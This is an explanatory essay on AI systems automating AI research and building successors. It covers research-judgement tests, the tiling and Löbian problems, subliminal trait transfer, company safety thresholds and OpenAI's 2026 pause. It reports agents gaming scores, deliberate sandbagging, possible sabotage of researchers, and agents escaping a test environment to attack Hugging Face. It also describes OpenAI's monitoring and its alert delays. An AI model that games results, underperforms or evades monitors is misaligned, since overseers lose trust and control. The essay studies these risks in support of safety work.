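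A sceptic can argue that choosing what to research matters most. Code and experiments are useful only if they help answer a worthwhile question, and a laboratory that pursues bad ideas ten times faster mostly uses up its computing budget sooner. On this view, Claude is a capable assistant that could not drive progress by itself.

Anthropic has tested part of this skill. It found 129 moments in real research sessions from early 2026 when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to each of those points and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which was shown how the session ended, rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better than what the researcher had done 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

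Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher chose badly, so 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. A second researcher who saw the same moments might also have beaten the original choice more often than not, but Anthropic does not report such a comparison. It did run the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and there the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If a share $q$ of all decisions were like the bad ones and the rest like the good ones, the judge would prefer the model's suggestion in a share

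$$0.64\,q + 0.20\,(1-q)$$

of cases. This passes one half only when $q$ is above about 68%, so the model would win most of the time only if researchers took a detour at about two decisions in three. The improvement from 51% to 64% is still worth taking seriously, since both models faced the same 129 moments and only five months separated the two results. These were also small decisions within an investigation that a person had already chosen. The test includes nothing like the choice between long documents and maths.

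Anthropic's main reply to the sceptic is that AI rarely advances through brilliant ideas. Inventions such as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at this. Anthropic adds that even if Claude never learns to choose problems well, people could spend nearly all their time choosing them, and each person could direct far more work than before. By Amdahl's law, the time they need to choose would then limit the pace.

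This reply is convincing about where most of the labour goes, but incremental research needs judgement too. Suppose a laboratory runs 200 experiments a month and 5% of them lead to an improvement, producing ten improvements. Agents that double the number of experiments would raise this to 20, and so would a researcher who picked experiments that work 10% of the time. Faster agents can make up for mediocre choices while people's time is the main limit, but once all the laboratory's chips are in use, extra proposals don't help unless they are better than the experiments already running.

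Anthropic may be moving in that direction. It reports that its staff, working with Claude, now come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue. OpenAI also expects compute to become a more important limit as other limits disappear. The sceptic's argument is therefore strongest for the largest training runs, which a company can afford only a few times a year, and weakest for small experiments that take an hour.

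Judgement might also be an ordinary skill that models learn late. Anthropic compares it to explaining why a joke is funny, which models failed at for a time and then learned. But people can check an explanation of a joke in seconds, whereas a company may need months and an expensive training run to find out whether it chose the right research direction, so a model would get far fewer examples to learn from.

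### What people still do

At OpenAI, people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. At Anthropic, they supply the goals, review much of the code and decide which results to trust. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found in its October assessment of Anthropic that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers described "signs of life", though, suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

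METR also attributed most of the doubled pace of progress to AI in the same assessment. The two findings are consistent, because a company can speed up a great deal while people remain involved at every important step. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence that a company has nearly removed people from the process.

To develop a successor without human involvement, AI would have to reach 5 on Epoch AI's scale for every task that the successor depends on, including the decisions. It would also have to be much more reliable. An agent that completes each task 46% of the time would finish a project that needs ten such tasks in a row about once in 2,400 attempts. At 79% per task, it would finish about 9% of the time. For an even chance of finishing, it would have to complete each task 93% of the time in a ten-task project and 99.3% of the time in a hundred-task project.

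The calculation assumes that nobody notices a failure until the end. An agent that recognises its mistakes can go back and try again, so it could finish a long project even if each attempt had a much lower success rate. But it has to judge its own results correctly, which is hard when a failure produces a misleading score rather than a crash. In Anthropic's April experiment, research agents raised their scores without solving the problem, and people had to catch them.

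The system would also need chips, electricity and permission to use them. A company can keep requiring a person to approve their use long after its agents could manage without approval, so human involvement can reflect policy as well as ability. The amount of approval can also be a misleading measure of how much people control. Claude already checks proposed changes to Anthropic's code before the company merges them, and Anthropic found that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. If Claude wrote nearly all the code and did nearly all the checking, a person might still approve every change without understanding most of them.

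## Whether a successor would keep its builder's aims

An agent that did most of the work of building a new model would choose training examples, write the code that scores answers, and decide which test results were good enough. These choices would shape how the new model behaves, and so could affect its aims, meaning whatever its behaviour reliably works towards, whether or not it wants anything.

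A successor could keep its builder's aims even if people never intended them. Keeping those aims is desirable only if they are close to what people intended. Suppose developers wanted a coding agent to write working code, but it learned to make tests pass by any means, including cheating. If it builds a successor that also cheats, the successor has kept the wrong aims. If people first remove the cheating from the training data, the successor may be honest instead.

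### Small faults over many generations

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models "could compound as the models build their successors", becoming more frequent and less well understood until people lose control. A simple calculation shows why a low rate of faults could matter. If each generation has a 1% chance of a harmful change that nobody notices, the chance of at least one such change in twenty generations is

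$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

and over a hundred generations it is 63%.

The 1% is invented, and the calculation assumes that it stays the same, that each generation's risk is independent of the others, and that nobody repairs the damage. Changing these assumptions makes a large difference. If developers have a 20% chance in each generation of finding and removing an existing fault, the probability that the current model has one levels off at about 5%. If faults are never repaired and each model is harder to check than the last, so that the 1% grows by a tenth every generation, the chance of a harmful change within twenty generations is 44%. If checking instead improves, so that the 1% shrinks by a tenth every generation, that chance is 8%, and it stays below 10% even for an endless chain.

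The calculation also treats a fault as either present or absent. The word "compound" suggests the worse possibility that a slight fault in one model becomes a serious one in its descendants. Finding out whether that happens requires experiments.

### Trusting a successor that nobody can predict

A builder could avoid these odds if it could prove that its successor was safe before switching it on. But a builder that could predict everything its successor would do would have little need for the successor, a point that Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) call the Vingean principle in *Understanding Trust*. The builder therefore has to rely on general properties of the successor. In their terms, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity. A set of properties "tiles" if earlier versions of an agent trust later ones, so that the properties repeat like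 the pattern on a tiled floor.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that rely on formal proof. Suppose a builder takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe, using a fixed set of axioms and rules called $T$. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same $T$ but finds proofs much faster. The builder knows that the successor will act only when $T$ proves the action safe. To conclude that the action really is safe, it needs $T$ to establish, for every action $a$,

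$$\text{if } T \text{ proves that } a \text{ is safe, then } a \text{ is safe.}$$

This looks harmless, but Löb's theorem, a result in logic closely related to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, rules it out. For any statement $\varphi$, and any $T$ strong enough to describe its own proofs,

$$\text{if } T \vdash \big(\mathrm{Prov}_T(\varphi) \rightarrow \varphi\big), \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi$$

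where $\vdash$ means "proves" and $\mathrm{Prov}_T(\varphi)$ means "$T$ proves $\varphi$". So $T$ can establish that its proof of a statement would be reliable only if it already proves the statement. Let $\varphi$ be "it is safe to release this virus". If $T$ established the general rule that the builder needs, it would also prove that releasing the virus is safe, along with every other claim of safety, true or false. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this inability to establish trust the Löbian obstacle.

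The builder can avoid the obstacle by giving its successor weaker axioms. If the builder adds to $T$ the axiom that $T$'s proofs are reliable, it can approve a successor that uses only $T$. But that successor can't approve another that also uses $T$. A builder that starts with twenty layers of such axioms can approve a chain of only twenty successors, each with weaker axioms than the last. Von Neumann had shown that a machine need not be more complicated than what it builds, but this method requires the builder to have stronger axioms than its successor.

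Later work removed part of the problem. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with pointing out that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs. They sketch tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility. These agents use updateless decision theory, so they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation they would face.

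One theorem covers an agent that chooses its response to every possible situation in a single calculation. If results depend only on what the agent does, not on how it thinks, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it could have chosen the modified behaviour from the start. But this agent makes all its later decisions in advance, so it never has to trust a version of itself that it can't predict.

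The other main result covers an agent that decides as each situation comes up. This is more realistic, but such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose the agent must press a red or green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It gets \$10 for pressing green both times, \$5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other self will press red with probability $q$, red is worth $5q$ dollars and green $10(1-q)$, so it presses red whenever $q$ is above two thirds. Such an agent would have a reason to rewrite itself. The theorem excludes these cases by assuming that the agent's separate choices are coordinated, which Demski and colleagues call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". They then try more detailed assumptions, but say that tiling theorems are a long way from offering much practical advice.

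The Löbian obstacle does not prevent companies or language models from building successors, since neither waits for a proof of safety. But a more capable system is still hard to predict, and tests can only sample its behaviour. Even a perfect tiling theorem would not guarantee good aims, because an agent that met its conditions would keep harmful aims as reliably as good ones.

### Salib's argument that AI systems would hold back

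An AI system may have a reason not to build a successor if it can't be sure of the successor's aims. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) argues that the standard reasons for people to fear a more capable AI apply equally to an AI deciding whether to build one.

Salib, a law professor, gives two reasons why the builder may gain no advantage over people by copying its own goal into the successor. If the builder's goal is to maximise the paper clips that it makes itself, a successor with the same goal would compete with it for steel. The builder may also not have the goal that its developers wrote down. Salib cites an AI trained in a virtual world where it needed keys to open chests and was rewarded for each chest. Keys were always scarcer than chests, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In a new world with twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the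 available keys before opening the last chest. It had apparently learned to pursue keys as well as chests.

Salib imagines a paper clip machine that has learned in this way to value bending metal. It trains a successor with the same reward, and the successor discovers that casting metal is faster and learns to value casting. The successor does better on the original reward but fails to preserve the builder's aim of bending metal. The builder can't simply copy that aim into the successor, because it is spread across billions of weights that nobody knows how to interpret.

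What happens next depends on the order in which an AI acquires three abilities: recognising this risk, improving AI, and aligning the improved system. Of the six possible orders, Salib thinks the one listed here is the most likely, because most people can understand the risk, few can improve on the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI that acquired them in this order would stop improving at roughly human level until it had solved alignment, so Salib predicts a plateau there, "at least if AIs have their way".

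A system could improve in ways that need not change its aims, such as running more copies of itself or getting faster chips. Salib answers that copies with self-centred goals would compete, that building faster hardware requires large, visible projects, and that running much faster might itself change a system's priorities. The answer about copies is the weakest, because an agent that works towards a functioning codebase, rather than its own share of the credit, has no reason to compete with a copy that has the same goal.

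The argument also has a selection problem. Chalmers noted that a single system might be enough to restart progress. That system is likely to be one that places little value on keeping its aims, or one whose aims are simple enough to pass on reliably, and neither property makes the aims good for people. A change of aims may also go unnoticed until it is too late to reverse. In a discussion of the argument, Salib accepts that a successor whose values had drifted would want to keep the new ones, and doubts that an AI could predict the drift unless it could interpret its own weights.

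*Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* argues instead that an AI able to improve itself probably would, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. The AI might learn to edit its own weights, or design a new kind of AI that it could understand. If so, the obstacle Salib describes would be temporary. But people might not like the changes the AI made.

Events since Salib first posted the paper in May 2023 don't fit the prediction well. Language models could already explain the risk argument then. They now write most of Anthropic's code, and progress has sped up. These events don't clearly refute the argument, because it concerns systems that pursue lasting goals of their own, and today's models may have no such goals or may have learned to put instructions first. But they do show that a model can understand the risk and still help build its successor when asked.

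The restraint that Salib describes would not be entirely reassuring. To protect themselves, AI systems might also stop people from building better ones by corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code or producing misleading results. This would be sabotage, even though it would slow down a process that many people fear.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A builder can also pass on a trait without anyone intending it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can acquire a trait from another model's output even when that output is unrelated to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. Their paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

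In the basic experiment, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, then ask it to continue random sequences of numbers. A filter removes every reply containing anything but correctly formatted numbers. The researchers then train a "student", a copy of the same original model, on 10,000 of the remaining replies and ask it to name its favourite animal. The student often chooses the owl, though the replies contained only numbers. Cloud and colleagues also passed on a tendency towards misaligned behaviour, and used computer code and written reasoning as well as numbers.

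van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the test with other traits and models. After training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for Donald Trump, a Qwen student named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on an ordinary model's numbers. That is a striking case but not a typical one. Students trained on the numbers of elephant-, dog- and tiger-loving teachers became less likely to name those animals. The effect was weaker in a Gemma model and almost absent in Ministral, for reasons nobody has yet established.

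Filtering is a poor defence because there may be nothing visible to remove. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers from a teacher model that favoured pandas from ordinary ones, it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. Ordinary performance tests may not help either. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) points out that subliminal learning, unlike model collapse, need not make a student model perform worse.

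The shared starting point explains how numbers can carry a preference for owls. Let $\Delta$ be the small change in weights that gives the teacher its trait, and let the matrix $J$ describe how the model's replies to number prompts respond to a change in each weight. The teacher's replies then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. In the simplest case, a small training step that brings the student's replies closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by $\eta J^{\mathsf T}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is a positive step size. Comparing the direction of this change with the teacher's gives

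$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta J^{\mathsf T} J \Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The result can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's trait and usually moves towards it. A student with different original weights has a different $J$, so imitating the same numbers may move it in an unrelated direction.

Experiments mostly agree that traits do not pass easily between models with different origins. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a Qwen student trained on numbers generated by a cat-loving OLMo teacher named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. This limit may apply less to ordinary prose. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which natural language carried traits between models with different architectures. A company that trains each generation from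 scratch is therefore better protected against inherited traits than one that keeps refining the same original model, but it may not be completely safe.

The training method matters too. Most of the later experiments used LoRA, which saves computation by leaving a model's original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transmission disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transmission also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. With the same instructions as in training, a student mentioned wolves in up to 50% of answers. Without any instructions, it did so in about 13%, not far above the original model's 9%. These findings make accidental transmission between leading models look less likely, but don't rule it out. Cloud and colleagues got many of their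 results through OpenAI's training service, and OpenAI does not disclose the service's method.

### What happens after several generations

Vo and colleagues tested whether such a trait would survive a longer chain. They trained a Qwen model to prefer owls, used its numbers to train a fresh copy of the original model, used that copy's numbers to train the next, and continued for ten generations. The first model mentioned owls in every answer, the second in 55.6% and the last in 21.1%. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. After the initial drop, the rate fell by an average of about 10% per generation, so the trait persisted but did not grow stronger.

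Vo and colleagues chose two of their three chains because the teachers' replies mostly passed the filter, so these figures probably overstate how well traits usually survive. But a behavioural test can also miss a trait. When the researchers removed the usual instructions, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, though measurements inside the network still showed a shift in the teacher's direction. Adding that shift to the original model made it mention owls in 19% of answers under the same conditions. A successor could therefore pass a test in one setting and show its inherited trait in another.

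Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested more directly whether traits grow. They gave models one of seven traits, including flattery, contempt for people, misalignment and a mystical tone much like that of the early Claude conversations, then repeatedly trained new models on the previous ones' writing. Another model scored each trait out of 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if it rose at least 15 points above its initial level in the fourth round or later. This happened in only 12 of 270 runs that used free-form documents. Small changes could reverse the outcome. One trait grew with 24 starting examples but almost vanished by the sixth round with 26. The models also tended to become incoherent as a trait grew, and one eventually wrote almost nothing but emoji.

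Growth was much more reliable when the training rewarded each model for preferring its predecessor's replies to the original model's, and when each round continued from the last round's weights. Restarting from the original model mostly prevented growth. The set-up artificially assumes that users always prefer the newest model's habits, but developers do use preferences to refine their models. A company that continuously refines one model has more reason to worry about compounding than one that starts again each time.

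These results are decent evidence that a small fault won't necessarily grow just because models learn from one another's text. They are weaker evidence about an AI that builds its successor, because people designed the training in every experiment. An AI that also wrote the reward code could introduce the same fault repeatedly, or reward it by mistake.

Developers may also be able to remove inherited traits. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes STIFLE, a method that detects a subliminal trait and prevents its transfer without anyone needing to know in advance what the trait is. So far its developers have tested it only on one Qwen model trained with LoRA. It also assumes that the trait appears consistently across tasks, so it might miss a fault that appears only in rare circumstances.

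### What developers can rule out today

The safety of a chain of successors would depend first on the model that starts it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe misalignment that is pervasive but still unknown is "very unlikely" in the company's models. It bases this on Anthropic's experience with earlier models and with models trained to be adversarial, an analysis of how the company trained its current models, and tests of their alignment. Anthropic judges that each piece of evidence alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document, the company has raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

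Several moderate reasons add up to a strong one only if they are reasonably independent. Suppose three checks would each miss a quarter of misaligned models. If their failures are independent, only about 1.6% of misaligned models would pass all three. If every check misses the same models, for example because those models recognise when they are being tested, 25% would pass all three. One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

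In October, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from the models' misalignment was low in July, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

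Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Even so, their reasoning is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on a chain of successors, because limited capability is the one source of safety that is certain to disappear as the models become more capable.

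### AI researchers that work on alignment

OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that automated research could make AI safer as well as more capable. The same agents that speed up training could look for better ways to detect and correct misalignment. In Anthropic's hopeful version of full recursive self-improvement, models are aligned well enough and have good enough research judgement to find and apply solutions that people have not reached. Anthropic adds that they might be wise enough to halt development if they could not find any. This resembles the restraint that Salib expects, except that the models would be protecting people's aims rather than their own.

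Some evidence supports the optimistic view. Anthropic's April 2026 agents made much more progress than two human researchers on getting a strong model to learn well from a weak one's labels. This problem is relevant because people or older models would have to supervise each new generation. If such work made every generation a little easier to check, the total risk could stay small however many generations followed, as in the calculation where the 1% shrinks by a tenth each time. A modest early advantage for alignment research could therefore be very valuable.

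But the agents would have to produce alignment research that people could trust before anyone was sure the agents were aligned. Anthropic's risk report considers "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms across many pieces of work. An agent that did this could slow alignment research while doing excellent work on capabilities. Even an honest agent could make slower progress on alignment than on capabilities, because it is harder to measure whether a model has acquired a harmful aim than whether code runs faster.

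Researchers can partly solve the measurement problem by planting faults themselves. If they give a model a hidden trait and ask agents to develop a method for finding it, they can check the result without trusting the agents. Subliminal learning is one way to create such tests, because the researchers know which trait they gave the teacher and the student's training data contain no obvious sign of it. But agents that become very good at finding planted faults might still miss a kind of misalignment that nobody has thought to plant.

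## Proposals to keep people in charge of the process

Developers that can't rule out hidden faults in their current models still have to decide whether to train the next ones. In 2026 the leading companies mostly made this decision under rules they had written themselves, and many of their staff asked governments to take over part of the decision.

### The companies' own thresholds

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each have a policy that defines a dangerous level of AI research ability and sets out what the company will do when a model reaches it. The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026). Google's security levels follow a scale from the research organisation RAND for how well a company protects its model weights from theft.

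| Company and level | Definition | What the company promises |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The same effect as giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | Strong security |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | To "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards |
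| Google, acceleration | AI use has led to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Level 3 security, and a review before release or high-risk internal use |
| Google, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | The same review, and level 4 security, which Google says the whole field must adopt |
| Anthropic | AI could replace all its research staff at up to five times the cost, or progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of AI | Logs of all critical development work, alignment tests, and risk reports with outside review |

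These thresholds differ widely. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its model o1 to o3. OpenAI gives four weeks as a fifth of the usual time, so the step would take about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace and ten at double that pace. Double the 2024 pace is roughly Anthropic's threshold, and METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has about doubled, but ten weeks per generation is much too slow to count as Critical at OpenAI. Google doesn't put a number on "substantially".

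Anthropic revised its definition in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July version, AI can make progress much faster than it would otherwise be and still not meet the threshold. For example, if ideas became so hard to find that the pace of progress would have halved without AI, and AI restored the old pace, the threshold would not be met, because a steady trend gives little reason to expect an explosion. That is sensible for detecting runaway growth, but it doesn't cover every way people could lose control of the research. AI could do nine-tenths of the research at a steady pace while people understood less and less of it, and neither part of the definition would apply.

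A threshold based only on full automation would also come late. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised Anthropic's February risk report for missing the possibility that research speeds up substantially before it is fully automated. Capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic wrote in August that it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

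Of the three companies, only OpenAI promises to stop development at its threshold. But its leadership can reject the advice of the internal safety group, subject to oversight by a board committee. Fortune (2025) reported that under its framework, OpenAI could also release a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Google requires its review before it releases a model or uses it internally in high-risk ways, but explicitly not before it develops the model further.

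GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, Anthropic has promised to delay in only two situations. One is when it has a dangerous model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The other is when every competitor with such a model has strong protections and Anthropic has yet to match them. In a close race with even one careless competitor, which seems the most likely case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

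Anthropic's reason is that if one developer stops while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky adds that the company could always revise the policy, so the old promises were never as binding as they looked. This is a fair point, but it also supports critics who think company promises are too weak to rely on.

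In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz expects companies to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to be careful with a model that is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He still wants companies to honour their thresholds when they think a crossing shouldn't count. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, considers the latest version of Google's framework an improvement but objects that it still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability.

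### Who can use the strongest models

A company can also restrict what outsiders do with a model. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and blocked tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 lacked those blocks and went only to a few trusted partners. Anthropic also limited the use of Fable 5 for developing frontier language models. These limits drew criticism, and the company has since revised them.

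Google's framework gives a general reason to restrict access to models that speed up AI research. Someone with unrestricted access could use one to develop more powerful models and other dangerous abilities. A block on biology alone would not help much if a user could build a second model without the block.

However, AI research is hard to separate from ordinary programming. A request to make a training program run faster could come from a rival company, a hospital that trains a model to read X-rays, or a student. A filter strict enough to stop the rival would probably stop many of the others, and a determined rival could split its project into pieces that each look harmless.

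Limits on customers also don't restrict the developer's own use of its models. Axios reports that Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 and a stronger unreleased model, which the company calls Model 2, "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. The best argument that access limits concentrate power is that a developer's lead may grow if only it can use its best model for AI research. People inside the companies share the concern about concentrated power. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, warns of a world in which a few people with a large computer can do what used to take thousands of experts. Access limits can slow the spread of AI research ability, but they can't keep people in charge of the company with the most of that ability.

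### What companies have to disclose

In its September report on research acceleration, OpenAI proposed that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track our progress toward RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement. OpenAI argued that the public can't take part in decisions about such systems without knowing how they develop inside the companies. The report contains examples of what a company might track, such as how often agents succeed and how often people have to intervene, but OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. A legal requirement would need common definitions, because otherwise each company could choose the figures that suited it.

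Existing laws only partly cover models that a company uses internally and never releases. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the summaries are confidential.

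The California law also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Anthropic's chief architect said most Claude models released in 2026 were below that figure, so the law's rules on internal use may not apply to them, even though some advanced the state of the art. The European Union's AI Act mainly governs models that companies place on the European market, so it is harder to apply to a model used only inside a company. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May explaining how its practices fit the California law and the EU's code of practice.

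Anthropic goes further in its voluntary disclosure, promising that its risk reports will cover certain internal models, including at least any it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The public knows about Model 2, which the company has no plans to release, because Anthropic described it in the August report.

Voluntary disclosure depends on the company, though. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* argues that Anthropic missed a disclosure that its own policy required when it deployed Mythos Preview in April. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, a few days before OpenAI published its proposal, evidence emerged that the company's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that it had not disclosed this. Both cases are reasons to make the rules compulsory, although neither shows that the companies hide most of what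 happens.

### OpenAI's pause in July and August 2026

In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service that its training runs depended on. It later restored the service with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

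OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company now isolates programs that run code written by models and separates risky work from the internet. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after the system first detected a problem, which is a long time for a program that can attack other computers. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches.

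On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyber abilities, and restricted the model to more secure research environments. OpenAI said publicly that it could not rule out such abilities. In the following week, the number of chips used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the number used for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

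These figures reveal how little the total changed. If $A$ is the number of chips previously working on Astra-class models and $O$ the number working on the others, then

$$0.172\,O \approx 0.85 \times 0.592\,A, \qquad\text{so}\qquad O \approx 2.9\,A$$

Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in these workloads, but total use fell by only about 2%. The figures cover only one week of reinforcement learning, though OpenAI's researchers also said they had found other uses for the freed chips.

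The August restrictions were meant to keep a possibly dangerous model in a secure environment, and moving chips to weaker models is compatible with that purpose. The restrictions would have been a poor way to slow AI research as a whole. OpenAI similarly argues that discussions about the pace of AI should also cover what happens to the computing power that a restriction frees.

The episode is also the best available test of a company threshold. OpenAI accepted delays and considerable expense, and on 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, so the thresholds have some effect. But OpenAI alone decided when the safeguards were good enough, and it began to release Astra in early September, about four weeks after the warning. Kahn notes that Astra was the first model the company had rated as a critical cybersecurity risk.

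### Slowing down together

Three days after the release, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared safety standards exist. He also wants policies like OpenAI's and Anthropic's to become mandatory for further development, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

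Pachocki nevertheless still directs OpenAI's research towards recursive self-improvement, because he thinks it is the only way to stay at the frontier. He thinks the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other people's AI. He also points out that progress on alignment has usually come with general progress. For example, developers could monitor written reasoning only once they had built models that reason in writing. A long pause might therefore delay some of the safety work it was meant to make time for.

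Kahn calls the argument from defence circular, since it answers the danger of powerful AI with more powerful AI. It is not quite circular if other developers will build dangerous systems anyway, because a careful developer would then need a defence against them. But the argument then depends on what other developers do, and it is much weaker if they can all agree to slow down.

Support for such an agreement grew quickly in 2026. In June, OpenAI called for an international organisation that could make it possible to slow frontier development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had petitioned the US government to back an international framework for the same purpose, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*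 (2026).

Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so. Taken at face value, this makes the situation easier to resolve than a true prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing whatever the other does. A company that would rather pause if the others do mainly needs to know that they have.

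Nobody has yet been able to provide that assurance. When OpenAI held back Astra in August, Anthropic did not broadly slow its own development. One AI analyst told Axios that Anthropic would probably reach human-level AI first if it alone kept going. Anthropic's offer didn't apply, because OpenAI's pause was partial and nobody had verified it. But outsiders can't tell whether a company is waiting for verifiable conditions or never intends to stop.

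#### Why a pause is hard to verify

Anthropic compares the problem with arms control. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union could inspect each other's missile sites. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and the chips and electricity they need have many other uses. Anyone who secretly continues training could also take the lead.

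OpenAI's August figures show why a pause is hard to verify. An inspector who measured the total number of chips in use, or the electricity they consumed, would have seen a fall of about 2% and could easily have missed it. To confirm that a company has paused, inspectors need to know what its chips are computing. That probably requires access to code and records that the company considers its most valuable secrets, and that a rival or a foreign government would be eager to see.

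The agreement would also have to define what counts as stopping. A ban on the largest training runs would be the easiest to check, but a company could still run thousands of small experiments. If these produced better algorithms, the company could apply them all at once when the pause ended. A similar backlog of research may have contributed to OpenAI's sudden progress in early 2026. Banning small experiments too would be harder to enforce and would stop much alignment research.

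Inspections don't have to be perfect to deter cheating. Suppose a secret lead is worth $G$ to a company, being caught costs it $L$, and inspectors catch a cheat with probability $d$. Cheating doesn't pay if

$$d > \frac{G}{G+L}$$

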